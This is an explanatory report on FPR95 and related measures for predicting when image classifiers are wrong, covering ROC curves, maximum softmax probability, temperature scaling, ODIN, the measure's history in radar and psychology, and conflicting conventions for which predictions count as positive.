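# False-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate and related measures for predicting classifier failures

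## Deciding whether to trust a prediction as a detection problem

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Some of its labels will be wrong, and in use there are no true labels to check them against. Failure prediction, which some papers call misclassification detection, is the task of deciding, without the true label, whether a given prediction is correct.

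Researchers score this task with measures from radar, psychology and medical imaging. These measures apply to image classification when the question is whether a given label is right, rather than which label to choose. A common one is the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. When a system accepts enough predictions to keep 95% of the correct ones, FPR95 is the share of all wrong predictions that it also accepts, so lower is better.

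### One photograph, one score, one threshold

A classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and deer computes three raw numbers, called logits, for each photograph. For one photograph, the logits might be 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Here the powers are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is cat.

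A confidence score is a number assigned to a prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. The simplest choice is the largest softmax probability, which is 0.844 in this case. It is usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), though some papers call it the maximum class probability. With K classes, it lies between 1/K and 1, inclusive.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) accept the prediction for input x if its confidence κ(x) is at least a user-chosen threshold δ, and otherwise reject it. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the "cat" prediction and a threshold of 0.90 rejects it, but the label is "cat" either way. After a rejection, the system can hand the case to a person or to a backup with other sensors, or raise an alarm. The textbook *Mathematics of Data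 Science* (2026) classes the threshold as a decision parameter and not a model parameter, since an operator can change it without retraining the model.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) classifies peer reviews as human-written, AI-generated or refined by a language model. By default it picks the most probable class even when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.48, which is a poor basis for accusing a reviewer. Average confidence was 0.91 for correct predictions and 0.72 for wrong ones, so the developers could set a threshold of 0.80 and send everything below it to manual review. The classifier then handled 79% of reviews, with 94.7% accuracy on those. The gap between the two averages is evidence that the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The paper takes the averages to show that the scores are well calibrated, but calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities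 and how often predictions are correct.

The difference matters because softmax probabilities are often poor estimates of the chance that a prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and found that its wrong predictions had a mean MSP of 80%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted class had a probability of 91%. They attributed this partly to the exponential in the softmax, which magnifies small changes in the logits. In the cat example, raising the top logit from 3 to 4 moves the MSP from 0.844 to 0.936. Wrong predictions still tended to have lower MSP than correct ones, which is enough for failure prediction because it uses only the order of the scores.

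MSP is only one possible score. Corbière and colleagues object that it is always the largest probability, whether the predicted label is right or wrong, so the scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap. They would prefer the probability that the network gives to the true class. If that exceeds 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the prediction must be correct. If it is below 1/K, some other class must have a higher probability, because the K probabilities average 1/K, so the prediction must be wrong. The true class is unknown at the time of use, so they trained a second network to estimate this probability from the input. The same measures apply to the second network's output as to MSP, because they don't depend on how a score was produced.

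### From many classes to two groups

To find out how good a confidence score is, a researcher needs test data with known labels, which the classifier did not see in training. The researcher runs the classifier on every test input, writes down the predicted class and the score, and marks the prediction correct if it matches the true label. Six photographs are enough to show the bookkeeping (the numbers are invented):

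| Photograph | True class | Predicted class | Confidence score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.98 | correct |
| 2 | deer | deer | 0.95 | correct |
| 3 | dog | cat | 0.91 | wrong |
| 4 | cat | cat | 0.84 | correct |
| 5 | deer | dog | 0.62 | wrong |
| 6 | dog | dog | 0.55 | correct |

The researcher now discards the two columns of class names, leaving a list of scores, each marked correct or wrong. Four scores belong to correct predictions (0.98, 0.95, 0.84 and 0.55) and two to wrong ones (0.91 and 0.62). The score is now judged only by how well it separates the two groups, and here it does so imperfectly. Any threshold low enough to accept photograph 6 (0.55) also accepts both errors, and any threshold high enough to reject photograph 3 (0.91) also rejects photographs 4 and 6, which were classified correctly.

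The reduction works the same way for any number of classes, but it counts all errors alike. In a hospital, for example, a missed tumour would count as much as a false alarm. *Sem-Detect* separately counts the human reviews that the classifier mistakes for refined ones, because pooling all errors would hide the kind its developers most want to avoid.

### The four cells

Once a threshold is in place, each prediction is either accepted or rejected, and either correct or wrong. Suppose that a classifier labels 10,000 test images, gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong, and that some threshold splits them like this:

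| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,550 true positives (TP) | 200 false positives (FP) |
| Rejected | 950 false negatives (FN) | 300 true negatives (TN) |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 |

In this detection problem, correct predictions are the positive cases and wrong predictions are the negative ones, whatever the image's class. A false positive is a wrong prediction that the system accepts, which is usually the more harmful error. A false negative is a correct prediction that it rejects.

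- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct predictions that the system accepts: TP / (TP + FN) = 8,550 / 9,500 = 90%. Other fields know it as recall, sensitivity or hit rate.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong predictions that the system accepts: FP / (FP + TN) = 200 / 500 = 40%. In psychology this is the false-alarm rate.
- Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct: TP / (TP + FP) = 8,550 / 8,750 = 97.7%.
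- Accuracy is the share of all accept-or-reject decisions that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 8,850 / 10,000 = 88.5%.

TPR and FPR are each calculated from one column of the table, whereas precision is calculated from the top row, which combines both columns. The same system can therefore have an FPR of 40% and a precision of 97.7%. It accepts 40% of the errors, but there are so few errors that they make up only 2.3% of the predictions it accepts. Precision matters most to a person who acts on accepted predictions, while TPR and FPR are better suited to judging the score.

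Suppose the classifier had been wrong on 2,000 images instead of 500, with TPR and FPR unchanged. The system would accept 7,200 correct predictions and 800 wrong ones, and precision would fall to 90% even though the score separated correct from wrong predictions as well as before. Because precision also depends on the classifier's accuracy, calculating the TPR or FPR of *Sem-Detect* requires the classifier's accuracy over all reviews, in addition to the 94.7% precision and the 79% share of predictions accepted.

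### Why plain accuracy misleads

The example involves two accuracies that are easy to confuse. The classifier's accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, is 95%. The accuracy in the list above is for the later decision about whether to accept the label, and it is 88.5%.

If the threshold is lowered to zero, every prediction is accepted. All 9,500 correct predictions become true positives, all 500 wrong ones become false positives, and the accept-or-reject decision is 95% accurate. By this measure, a rule that catches no errors beats one that catches 300 of the 500. Hendrycks and Gimpel make the general point that when one group is much larger than the other, a detector can get high accuracy by always guessing the larger group. The problem is easy to see from TPR and FPR, which are both 100% when everything is accepted.

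Compared with accepting every prediction, each rejected error adds one right decision and each rejected correct prediction removes one. A threshold therefore raises the accuracy of these decisions only if more than half of the predictions it rejects are wrong. In the example, 300 of the 1,250 rejected predictions are wrong, or 24%, so the threshold lowers accuracy. Yet 24% may be an excellent result, given that only 5% of all predictions are wrong.

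With two classes, the larger of the two probabilities cannot be below 0.5. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), for instance, a model labels a response as hallucinated or not, and its confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. If such a score were perfectly calibrated, even the least confident predictions would be right at least half the time, so no threshold could make the accept-or-reject decisions more accurate than accepting every prediction.

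Accuracy treats a needless rejection and an accepted error as equally bad. That is appropriate when they are, but people generally add a reject option because they think an accepted error is worse.

### Why measures from signal detection carry over

A radar operator has to decide whether an aircraft is present, and reports one if the blip on the screen is strong enough. Analyzing this decision requires only a state of the world with two possible values and a number that tends to be higher in one of them, so the same analysis works outside radar. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence*, a cognitive science paper, notes that researchers apply it whenever a two-way response comes with a secondary number, such as confidence, response time or the firing rate of neurons. For a classifier, a correct prediction takes the place of the aircraft, and the confidence score takes the place of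 the blip's strength.

The decision can also be treated as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the prediction is wrong, and the system rejects it when the score reaches the threshold. Accepting a wrong prediction is then a Type I error, so the FPR is the Type I error rate and the TPR is the power of the test. Statisticians usually fix the Type I error rate, often at 5%, and find the resulting power, whereas FPR95 is the Type I error rate when the power is fixed at 95%.

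In both settings the rates are conditional on the true state, so the FPR is the fraction of wrong predictions that are trusted, however many wrong predictions there are. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, Swets (1988) argued that the "relative operating characteristic" yields the only available measure of accuracy that is not influenced by decision biases or prior probabilities. This is the curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds, more commonly called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

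A single pair of rates depends on the threshold as well as the score, while the whole curve covers every threshold. A stricter threshold can only lower TPR and FPR or leave them unchanged, and a looser one can only raise them or leave them unchanged. An FPR of 40% at a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15% at a TPR of 70% may therefore come from the same score at two thresholds. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, argued from this that sensitivity and specificity (1 − FPR), like accuracy, are limited as indices, and that varying the threshold leads naturally to the curve. A paper that reports a single FPR has to state how it set the threshold. The "95" in FPR95 means that the threshold is set to give a TPR of 95%.

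### What is different about a classifier's errors

In radar, an aircraft is present or absent regardless of the receiver, but whether a prediction is correct depends on the classifier that made it. The classifier under evaluation therefore also determines which cases are positive and which are negative. Suppose one classifier makes 500 errors on 10,000 images and a better one makes 300 on the same images. The better classifier must be correct on at least 200 images that the other got wrong. Its FPR is a share of its 300 errors, perhaps those hardest to eliminate, while the worse classifier's FPR is a share of 500. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Corbière (2022) writes that "every model induces its own binary classification problem". He concludes that these measures cannot directly compare different models, although they work well for comparing several confidence scores on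 the same model.

Psychologists encountered this complication much earlier, in studies of people. In a typical experiment, a subject decides whether a faint pattern was present and then rates their confidence. Analyzing the decision is called "type 1" signal detection, and analyzing the confidence rating is called "type 2". *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* describes the type 2 analysis in almost the same terms as failure prediction. It treats correct trials as "signal-present" and incorrect trials as "signal-absent", and pools the two ways of being correct. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) lays out the four possible outcomes, in which high and low confidence correspond to accepting and rejecting a classifier's prediction. High confidence in a correct answer is a type 2 hit, and high confidence in an incorrect answer is a type 2 false alarm.

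The classic index of signal detection, d′ (the distance between the two groups of scores in units of their spread), assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau report that this assumption is badly wrong for correct and incorrect answers, so d′ computed on confidence ratings shifts with a person's general readiness to feel confident. MSP doesn't fit the assumption any better, since it cannot exceed 1 and correct predictions tend to cluster just below that limit. Measures that only count cases on either side of a threshold, such as TPR, FPR and the ROC curve, don't require the scores to follow a particular distribution.

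Performance on the type 1 task also affects type 2 measures. A subject who guesses at random between two answers is right half the time by luck, and can't tell by introspection which guesses were right. If all trials were about equally difficult, we would therefore expect a more accurate classifier to have more detectable errors. But test images vary in difficulty. Some photographs are clear and others are blurred or ambiguous, so a score that tracks how hard the image is may account for much of the separation between correct and wrong predictions. The classifier's accuracy still affects type 2 measures, but the direction of the effect is harder to predict than in the laboratory.

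### Where the approach came from

Engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War to detect enemy objects by radar. After the war, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied the same problem of picking weak signals out of a cluttered screen or a noisy headphone. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematical papers on ideal detectors there in the 1950s. Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, and David Green and John Swets extended them into a general theory of how people detect and tell apart sensory stimuli.

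Psychologists gained a way to separate how well a person can detect something from how willing that person is to answer "yes". An observer who always answers "yes" never misses a signal, but the answers don't depend on the stimulus. Similarly, a system that accepts every prediction from a classifier never rejects a correct one, but it doesn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. Medical researchers adopted the method for similar reasons. By 1984 the medical literature also had an index of the same form as FPR95. In a review of statistical methods for ROC curves, McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed the false-positive ratio at a fixed true-positive ratio and showed how to put confidence limits around it.

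Others had treated a model's mistakes as a detection problem before Hendrycks and Gimpel. Corbière and colleagues credit earlier authors with suggesting the use of the predicted class's probability, and they describe work by Blatz and colleagues on machine translation that treated confidence estimation as a choice between correct and erroneous output. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper gave neural-network researchers a standard set of tasks, a baseline and agreed measures, with examples from vision, language and speech. It covered error and success prediction, which is failure prediction as described here, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. OOD detection means recognising an input from a different source than the training data, often of no known class, such as a photograph of a landscape shown to a classifier of handwritten digits.

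MSP is the baseline score for both failure prediction and OOD detection, but the two tasks label images differently. Failure prediction labels each image by whether the classifier got it right, while OOD detection labels it by which dataset the experimenter took it from. If the classifier gets an ordinary test image wrong, a good failure predictor should reject the image, but a good OOD detector should accept it as in-distribution. A score can therefore do well on one task and badly on the other, even though papers report both using the same measures. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported areas under ROC and precision-recall curves, not FPR95.

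Researchers have since applied this framing beyond image classifiers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* cites Hendrycks and Gimpel for the expectation that confidence should be higher for correct decisions than for errors. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) treats error detection in language models' answers as binary classification and reports the false-positive rate at a recall of 0.9, a measure similar to FPR95. It treats wrong answers as the positive class, so a false positive is a correct answer flagged as an error.

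## How the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is computed

To compute FPR95, a researcher uses the correct predictions to set a threshold and then counts how many wrong predictions reach it. If the test set gives n correct predictions and m wrong ones, the steps are:

1. Sort the correct predictions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Multiply n by 0.95 and round up to a whole number, k.
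3. Take the score of the k-th correct prediction as the threshold, τ. This is the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the correct predictions.
4. Count the wrong predictions whose score is τ or more, and divide by m.

As a formula:

FPR95 = (number of wrong predictions with score ≥ τ) / m

### An example with 25 predictions

Suppose that a classifier makes 25 predictions, 20 of them correct and 5 wrong, with these invented scores:

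- Correct: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.41
- Wrong: 0.89, 0.74, 0.62, 0.50, 0.35

Since 95% of the 20 correct predictions is 19, the threshold is the 19th-highest score among them, 0.58. It rejects one correct prediction, which scored 0.41. Three of the five wrong predictions (0.89, 0.74 and 0.62) score 0.58 or more, so FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%.

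The definition has to specify the highest threshold because lower ones can also give a TPR of 95%. A threshold of 0.50 accepts the same 19 correct predictions, but it also accepts a fourth error, which raises the FPR to 80%. The formula in *FPRx*, a documentation page for the Python library TorchUncertainty, instead uses the lowest threshold that reaches the target. Taken literally, that would accept every prediction and give an FPR of 100% for any score. The page's worked example follows the usual rule. With positives at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 and negatives at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. Three of the four negatives reach it, so the FPR is 75%.

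Rounding up can make the actual TPR higher than 95%. In that example, the threshold has to accept all three correct predictions, so the TPR is 100%. The same happens with any number of correct predictions below 20. With 30, k is 29 and the TPR is 96.7%. The discrepancy is negligible for a test set with thousands of correct predictions.

The threshold also depends on the labels of the test set. An operator who applies the 0.58 threshold to new photographs can expect a TPR near 95% only if those photographs resemble the test photographs, and even then the TPR will vary by chance.

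### Its place on the ROC curve

Other thresholds give other points on the ROC curve of the same 25 predictions:

| Threshold | Correct predictions accepted (TPR) | Wrong predictions accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.76 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.66 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.58 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.41 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

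The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up 5 percentage points for each correct prediction that passes it and right 20 points for each wrong one. FPR95 is the FPR at which the curve first reaches a TPR of 95%. Here that point is (60%, 95%), so FPR95 is 60%.

If the scores are unrelated to correctness, any threshold accepts about the same share of correct and wrong predictions, so FPR95 is about 95%. A value of 60% is therefore much better than random scores would give, even though it is above 50%. If every prediction has the same score, FPR95 is 100%, because any threshold that accepts at least 95% of the correct predictions also accepts all the wrong ones.

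A perfect score, which ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one, gives an FPR95 of 0%. An imperfect score can also give 0%, because the lowest-scoring 5% of correct predictions can be mixed in with the errors as long as the other 95% rank above every error.

### Only the order of the scores matters

The calculation uses the scores only to rank the predictions. Squaring all 25 scores moves the threshold from 0.58 to about 0.336, but the same 22 predictions reach it and FPR95 is still 60%. Any other transformation that preserves the ranking also leaves the result unchanged, so FPR95 carries no information about calibration.

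Much of the order makes no difference either, because FPR95 depends only on how many wrong predictions score at least as high as the 19th correct one. If the error at 0.89 had scored 0.995, the classifier's most confident prediction would be wrong, but FPR95 would still be 60%. A smaller change near the threshold, moving the error at 0.62 to 0.57, would lower FPR95 to 40%.

### Temperature scaling can change the order

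Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the class probabilities more equal, which can help calibrate an overconfident classifier. The scaling doesn't change the predicted class, because the largest logit is still the largest after the division.

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) make the stronger claim that temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of confidence scores, and therefore doesn't affect how well they separate errors from correct predictions. If so, FPR95 would be the same at every temperature.

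The claim is true for two classes, but it can fail for three or more. Here are two photographs, each with three logits:

| Photograph | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2.5, −10 | 0.622 | 0.450 |
| B | 1.3, 0, 0 | 0.647 | 0.363 |

B has the higher MSP at a temperature of 1, and A has the higher MSP at a temperature of 10. To see why, define a class's gap as the largest logit minus the logit of that class. The softmax formula then becomes:

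MSP = 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap/T) over the other classes)

A smaller sum means a higher MSP. A's gaps are 0.5 and 13, and both of B's gaps are 1.3. At a temperature of 1, the gap of 13 adds almost nothing, so A's sum is 0.607, while B's is 2 × 0.273, or 0.545, and B has the higher MSP. At a temperature of 10, A's sum is 0.951 + 0.273, or 1.224, and B's is 2 × 0.878, or 1.756, so A has the higher MSP. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.15. At low temperatures the MSP depends mostly on the gap to the closest rival class, and at high temperatures it depends on the average gap. With two classes there is only one gap, and the MSP increases with it at any temperature, so changing the temperature can't change the order.

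There is evidence of the same effect in real images. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) studied how well the MSP distinguishes images like the training data from images from another source. They found that raising the temperature alone could improve both FPR95 and the area under the ROC curve, although the gains levelled off above a temperature of about 100. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so the order must have changed. Corbière and colleagues cite this paper as an example of temperature scaling just before they say that the ranking is unaffected.

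Liang and colleagues explain the improvement with an approximation for high temperatures T, in which the MSP increases with U₁ − U₂/(2T). U₁ is the average gap and U₂ is the average squared gap. Familiar images tend to have a larger U₁, which raises their scores. But when a familiar and an unfamiliar image have similar values of U₁, the familiar one tends to have a larger U₂, which lowers its score. Raising the temperature shrinks the U₂ term, which removes most of this disadvantage.

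In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog had a logit for "dog" that was close to the one for "cat" and far from those for vehicles, much like photograph A. An unfamiliar image had one large logit and the rest close together, like photograph B.

This experiment means that a paper reporting FPR95 for the MSP of a classifier with more than two classes should state the temperature. It doesn't show how much temperature matters for failure prediction, where correct and wrong predictions come from the same kind of image.

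### From image patches to out-of-distribution images

Computer vision researchers were already using FPR95 to evaluate the matching of image patches. To combine photographs into a panorama, for instance, a program has to find small patches in different photographs that show the same physical point. It converts each patch into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and accepts two patches as a match if their descriptors are close enough. The positive cases here are pairs that do show the same point.

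*Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual test, which uses image patches from three scenes (Yosemite, Notre Dame and Liberty). Researchers train a program on one scene and test it on another, using 100,000 fixed pairs of patches, half of which match. FPR95 is the share of the 50,000 non-matching pairs that the program accepts as matches when it accepts 47,500 (95%) of the matching pairs. The paper calls FPR95 "the standard metric in previous works".

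Liang and colleagues used the same measure for OOD detection that year, without citing a source for it. Their positives were test images from the same dataset as the training images, so FPR95 was the share of OOD images that the detector accepted as familiar when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones. Their method, ODIN, applies temperature scaling and shifts every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the MSP. This shift tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

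The best-known ODIN result comes from a DenseNet, a type of image-classification network, trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were crops from TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection. FPR95 was 34.7% with the ordinary MSP and 4.3% with ODIN. With ODIN, the detector would therefore accept 43 of every 1,000 OOD images instead of 347. The area under the ROC curve rose only from 95.3% to 99.1%, so the improvement looks much larger in FPR95.

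The size of the improvement depended heavily on the network and the images. With a Wide ResNet and the same two sets of images, FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. A harder test used a DenseNet trained on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with the other 20 as the unfamiliar images. There, FPR95 fell only slightly, from 84.1% with the MSP to 81.1% with ODIN.

Liang and colleagues also chose the temperature and ε separately for each source of OOD images, by minimising FPR95 on 1,000 images from that source, and then reported FPR95 on the rest. In practice, an operator may not know what unfamiliar images to expect. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, say that because of this tuning, their own results are not directly comparable with those of Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues had already written that the choice of OOD images for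 tuning appears to be unimportant, and supported this with a further experiment.

One of their baseline results shows that FPR95 can be a poor guide to the rest of the ROC curve. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against images of random noise, the ordinary MSP had an FPR95 of 99.2%, worse than the 95% expected from a random score. But the area under the ROC curve was 84.3%, well above the 50% expected from a random score. Most CIFAR-100 images scored higher than most noise images, but the lowest-scoring 5% of CIFAR-100 images scored below almost all the noise images, and the threshold is set just above that 5%.

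Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", the average of the two error rates when the TPR is 95%. Since 5% of the positives are rejected at that TPR, the detection error equals 2.5% plus half of FPR95, so it adds no information to FPR95. For the TinyImageNet crops, it fell from 19.9% to 4.7%.

Work on OOD detection cites earlier work on patches for this measure. Hendrycks and colleagues call it FPRN, the false-positive rate at N% true-positive rate, and give three references for it. Two are patch-matching papers from 2016, by Balntas and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) cites the same two papers.

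### How it reached failure prediction

In their 2019 paper, Corbière and colleagues evaluated failure prediction with FPR95, the area under the ROC curve, and two areas under precision-recall curves. They call these four the standard metrics in the literature, citing Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper.

That citation supports only the three area measures, since Hendrycks and Gimpel didn't report FPR95. They chose area measures to avoid selecting a threshold, which they say depends on the trade-off between false negatives and false positives. Corbière and colleagues may have taken FPR95 from Liang and colleagues, whose paper they also cite, but they don't say so.

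*SURE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the measure among the metrics commonly used in failure prediction. For the MSP of a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, it reports an average FPR95 of 38.7% on CIFAR-10 and 60.7% on CIFAR-100 over three training runs. The paper's own training method lowered these to 28.6% and 58.9%. Even with this method, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct predictions on CIFAR-100 also kept more than half of the errors.

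### Why 95%?

None of these papers explains why the TPR should be 95% rather than, say, 90% or 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, arguing that a strict threshold allows clear comparisons between strong detectors and that it can be very useful to catch nearly all anomalies with few false alarms. This is a reason to choose a high TPR, but not 95% in particular, and they use 95% for images and 90% for text. The argument about catching anomalies also depends on their choice of OOD images as the positive class. In failure prediction as defined here, a system with a TPR of 95% keeps nearly all of the correct predictions but may still miss most of the errors.

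Comparing detectors at a high TPR is easier to justify, because two scores with areas under the ROC curve above 95% differ in area by a few points at most but can have very different FPR95 values, as in the ODIN result. But if the two ROC curves cross, the score that is better at 95% TPR may be worse at 80%, and FPR95 alone does not show this.

In *Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices*, Suárez, Buenaposada and Baumela (2021) consider FPR95 suitable for patch verification (deciding whether two image patches match). But they write that it is "far from the optimal operation point" for matching whole images, because there are so many negatives and false positives are harmful.

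The same FPR produces many more false matches when non-matching pairs greatly outnumber matching ones. For example, if two photographs have 1,000 patches each, there are a million possible pairs, of which at most 1,000 are true matches. A program with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% would accept at most 950 true matches and about 9,990 false ones. In the test with 50,000 matching and 50,000 non-matching pairs, the same rates give 47,500 true matches and 500 false ones.

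The results that Suárez and colleagues report fit their objection. On pairs of patches from Notre Dame, a neural-network descriptor called Tfeat-m* had an FPR95 of 3.1%, far better than the 22.0% of SIFT, an older descriptor designed by hand. But when they matched whole images from another dataset, SIFT did better, with a mean average precision of 56.4% compared with 40.6% for Tfeat-m*. Choosing between the two by FPR95 would therefore have given the worse descriptor for image matching. The two tests used different images, so the choice of operating point may not fully explain the reversal.

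The best threshold for failure prediction likewise depends on how many errors there are and how much harm they do. In the example with 25 predictions, raising the TPR from 90% to 95% accepts one more correct prediction and one more error, which is worthwhile only if accepting an error does less harm than rejecting a correct prediction. If accepting an error does three times as much harm, the total harm at a TPR of 95% is 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, counting each rejected correct prediction as 1. At a TPR of 80% it is 4 + 3 × 1 = 7, the lowest for any threshold on these predictions.

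## Whether correct or wrong predictions count as positive

Researchers use the name "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" for two different quantities, depending on which predictions they count as positive. If correct predictions are positive, as in the examples so far, it is the share of errors that a system accepts when it accepts 95% of the correct predictions. If errors are positive, it is the share of correct predictions that the system rejects when it rejects 95% of the errors. In this report, "FPR95" still means the first quantity, and "reversed FPR95" means the second. Lower is better for both. In the example with 25 predictions, FPR95 is 60% and reversed FPR95 is 50%.

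An operator who can reject only a few predictions needs FPR95. For instance, a company that labels customers' photographs may have enough staff to check only a few of them, so it has to keep nearly all the correct labels and wants to know how many wrong ones it will keep with them. A hospital that uses a classifier to look for tumours is more likely to need reversed FPR95, because it has to catch nearly all the errors and wants to know how many correct labels its doctors will also have to check.

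### Two points on one ROC curve

When errors are the positive class, a true positive is a rejected error and a false positive is a rejected correct prediction. The new rates follow from the old ones:

- new TPR = share of errors rejected = 1 − FPR
- new FPR = share of correct predictions rejected = 1 − TPR

Swapping the classes therefore moves each point (FPR, TPR) on the ROC curve to (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR). For example, the point (40%, 90%) moves to (10%, 60%). This reflects the curve across the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. A reflection doesn't change areas, so the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the same for both conventions, although the area under the precision-recall curve differs.

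Swapping the positive and negative classes changes the 95% point. The new TPR is 95% where the old FPR is 5%, so reversed FPR95 equals 1 − TPR at an FPR of 5%. If the null hypothesis is that the prediction is wrong, this is one minus the power of a test at the usual 5% significance level. FPR95 is measured where the original curve reaches a TPR of 95%, and reversed FPR95 where it reaches an FPR of 5%. These are generally different points, so neither value can be calculated from the other.

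### How far apart the two values can be

Suppose a confidence score, which need not be a probability, is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct predictions, and with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones.

In a normal distribution, 95% of values are higher than the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations. A threshold of 2 − 1.645 = 0.355 therefore keeps 95% of the correct predictions. About 43% of the wrong predictions score above this threshold, so FPR95 is about 43%. Catching 95% of the errors requires a threshold of 0 + 1.645 × 2 = 3.29. About 90% of the correct predictions score below this threshold, so reversed FPR95 is about 90%.

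Now take a second score with the same means but with the standard deviations exchanged:

| | Score A (correct: 1, wrong: 2) | Score B (correct: 2, wrong: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 81% | 81% |
| FPR95 | 43% | 90% |
| Reversed FPR95 | 90% | 43% |

Score A is better by FPR95, and score B is better by reversed FPR95. Neither is preferable by AUROC. Score A has a high reversed FPR95 because its values for errors are so spread out that some errors score higher than most correct predictions.

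If a classifier makes 9,500 correct predictions and 500 errors, using score A to keep 95% of the correct ones means rejecting about 760 predictions and accepting about 215 errors. Using it to catch 95% of the errors means accepting only 25 errors but rejecting about 9,040 of the 10,000 predictions, so the classifier saves almost no work.

### Both conventions in published work

The formulas in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) count accepted correct predictions as true positives and accepted failures as false positives. The paper labels failures 1 and successes 0, so a reader who assumes that 1 marks the positive class would get the convention backwards.

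Gorbett and Blanchard use the opposite convention in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020). They trained a detector on the internal activations of image classifiers to recognise misclassified, corrupted, out-of-distribution and adversarial images (images altered to fool the classifier). They count all of these as positive and correctly classified images as negative. They describe their use of a 95% TPR as "similar to past papers", but the earlier work they cite for the measure includes Liang and colleagues, who counted familiar images as positive, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who counted unfamiliar ones as positive.

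In some papers, readers have to infer the positive class from the results. In their 2019 paper, Corbière and colleagues name errors as the positive class for one of their area measures, but the main text doesn't name the positive class for FPR95. The positives were almost certainly the correct predictions, because the reported rates fit fractions of the number of errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, three scores for the same small network had FPR95 values of 5.56%, 10.00% and 3.33%, which are 5, 9 and 3 out of 90. For another network, the values were 14.87%, 12.31% and 11.79%, which are 29, 24 and 23 out of 195. A false-positive rate is a fraction of the negatives, and the MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so 90 and 195 are plausible numbers of errors but far too small to be numbers of correct predictions.

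*DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) avoids the ambiguity by calling a rejected correct prediction a false rejection and a rejected wrong prediction a true rejection. It reports the false-rejection rate (FRR) at a true-rejection rate (TRR) of 95%, which is reversed FPR95, with wrong predictions counted as positive.

Their baseline results look much better than those of Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, who report FPR95. Zhu and colleagues' decision rule outputs 1 for predictions it takes to be correct, which suggests that correct predictions are their positives. Both teams used the MSP of a DenseNet as the score:

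| | Zhu and colleagues | Granese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifier accuracy | 94.8% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rate at 95% | 38.6% (FPR95) | 18.2% (FRR at 95% TRR) |
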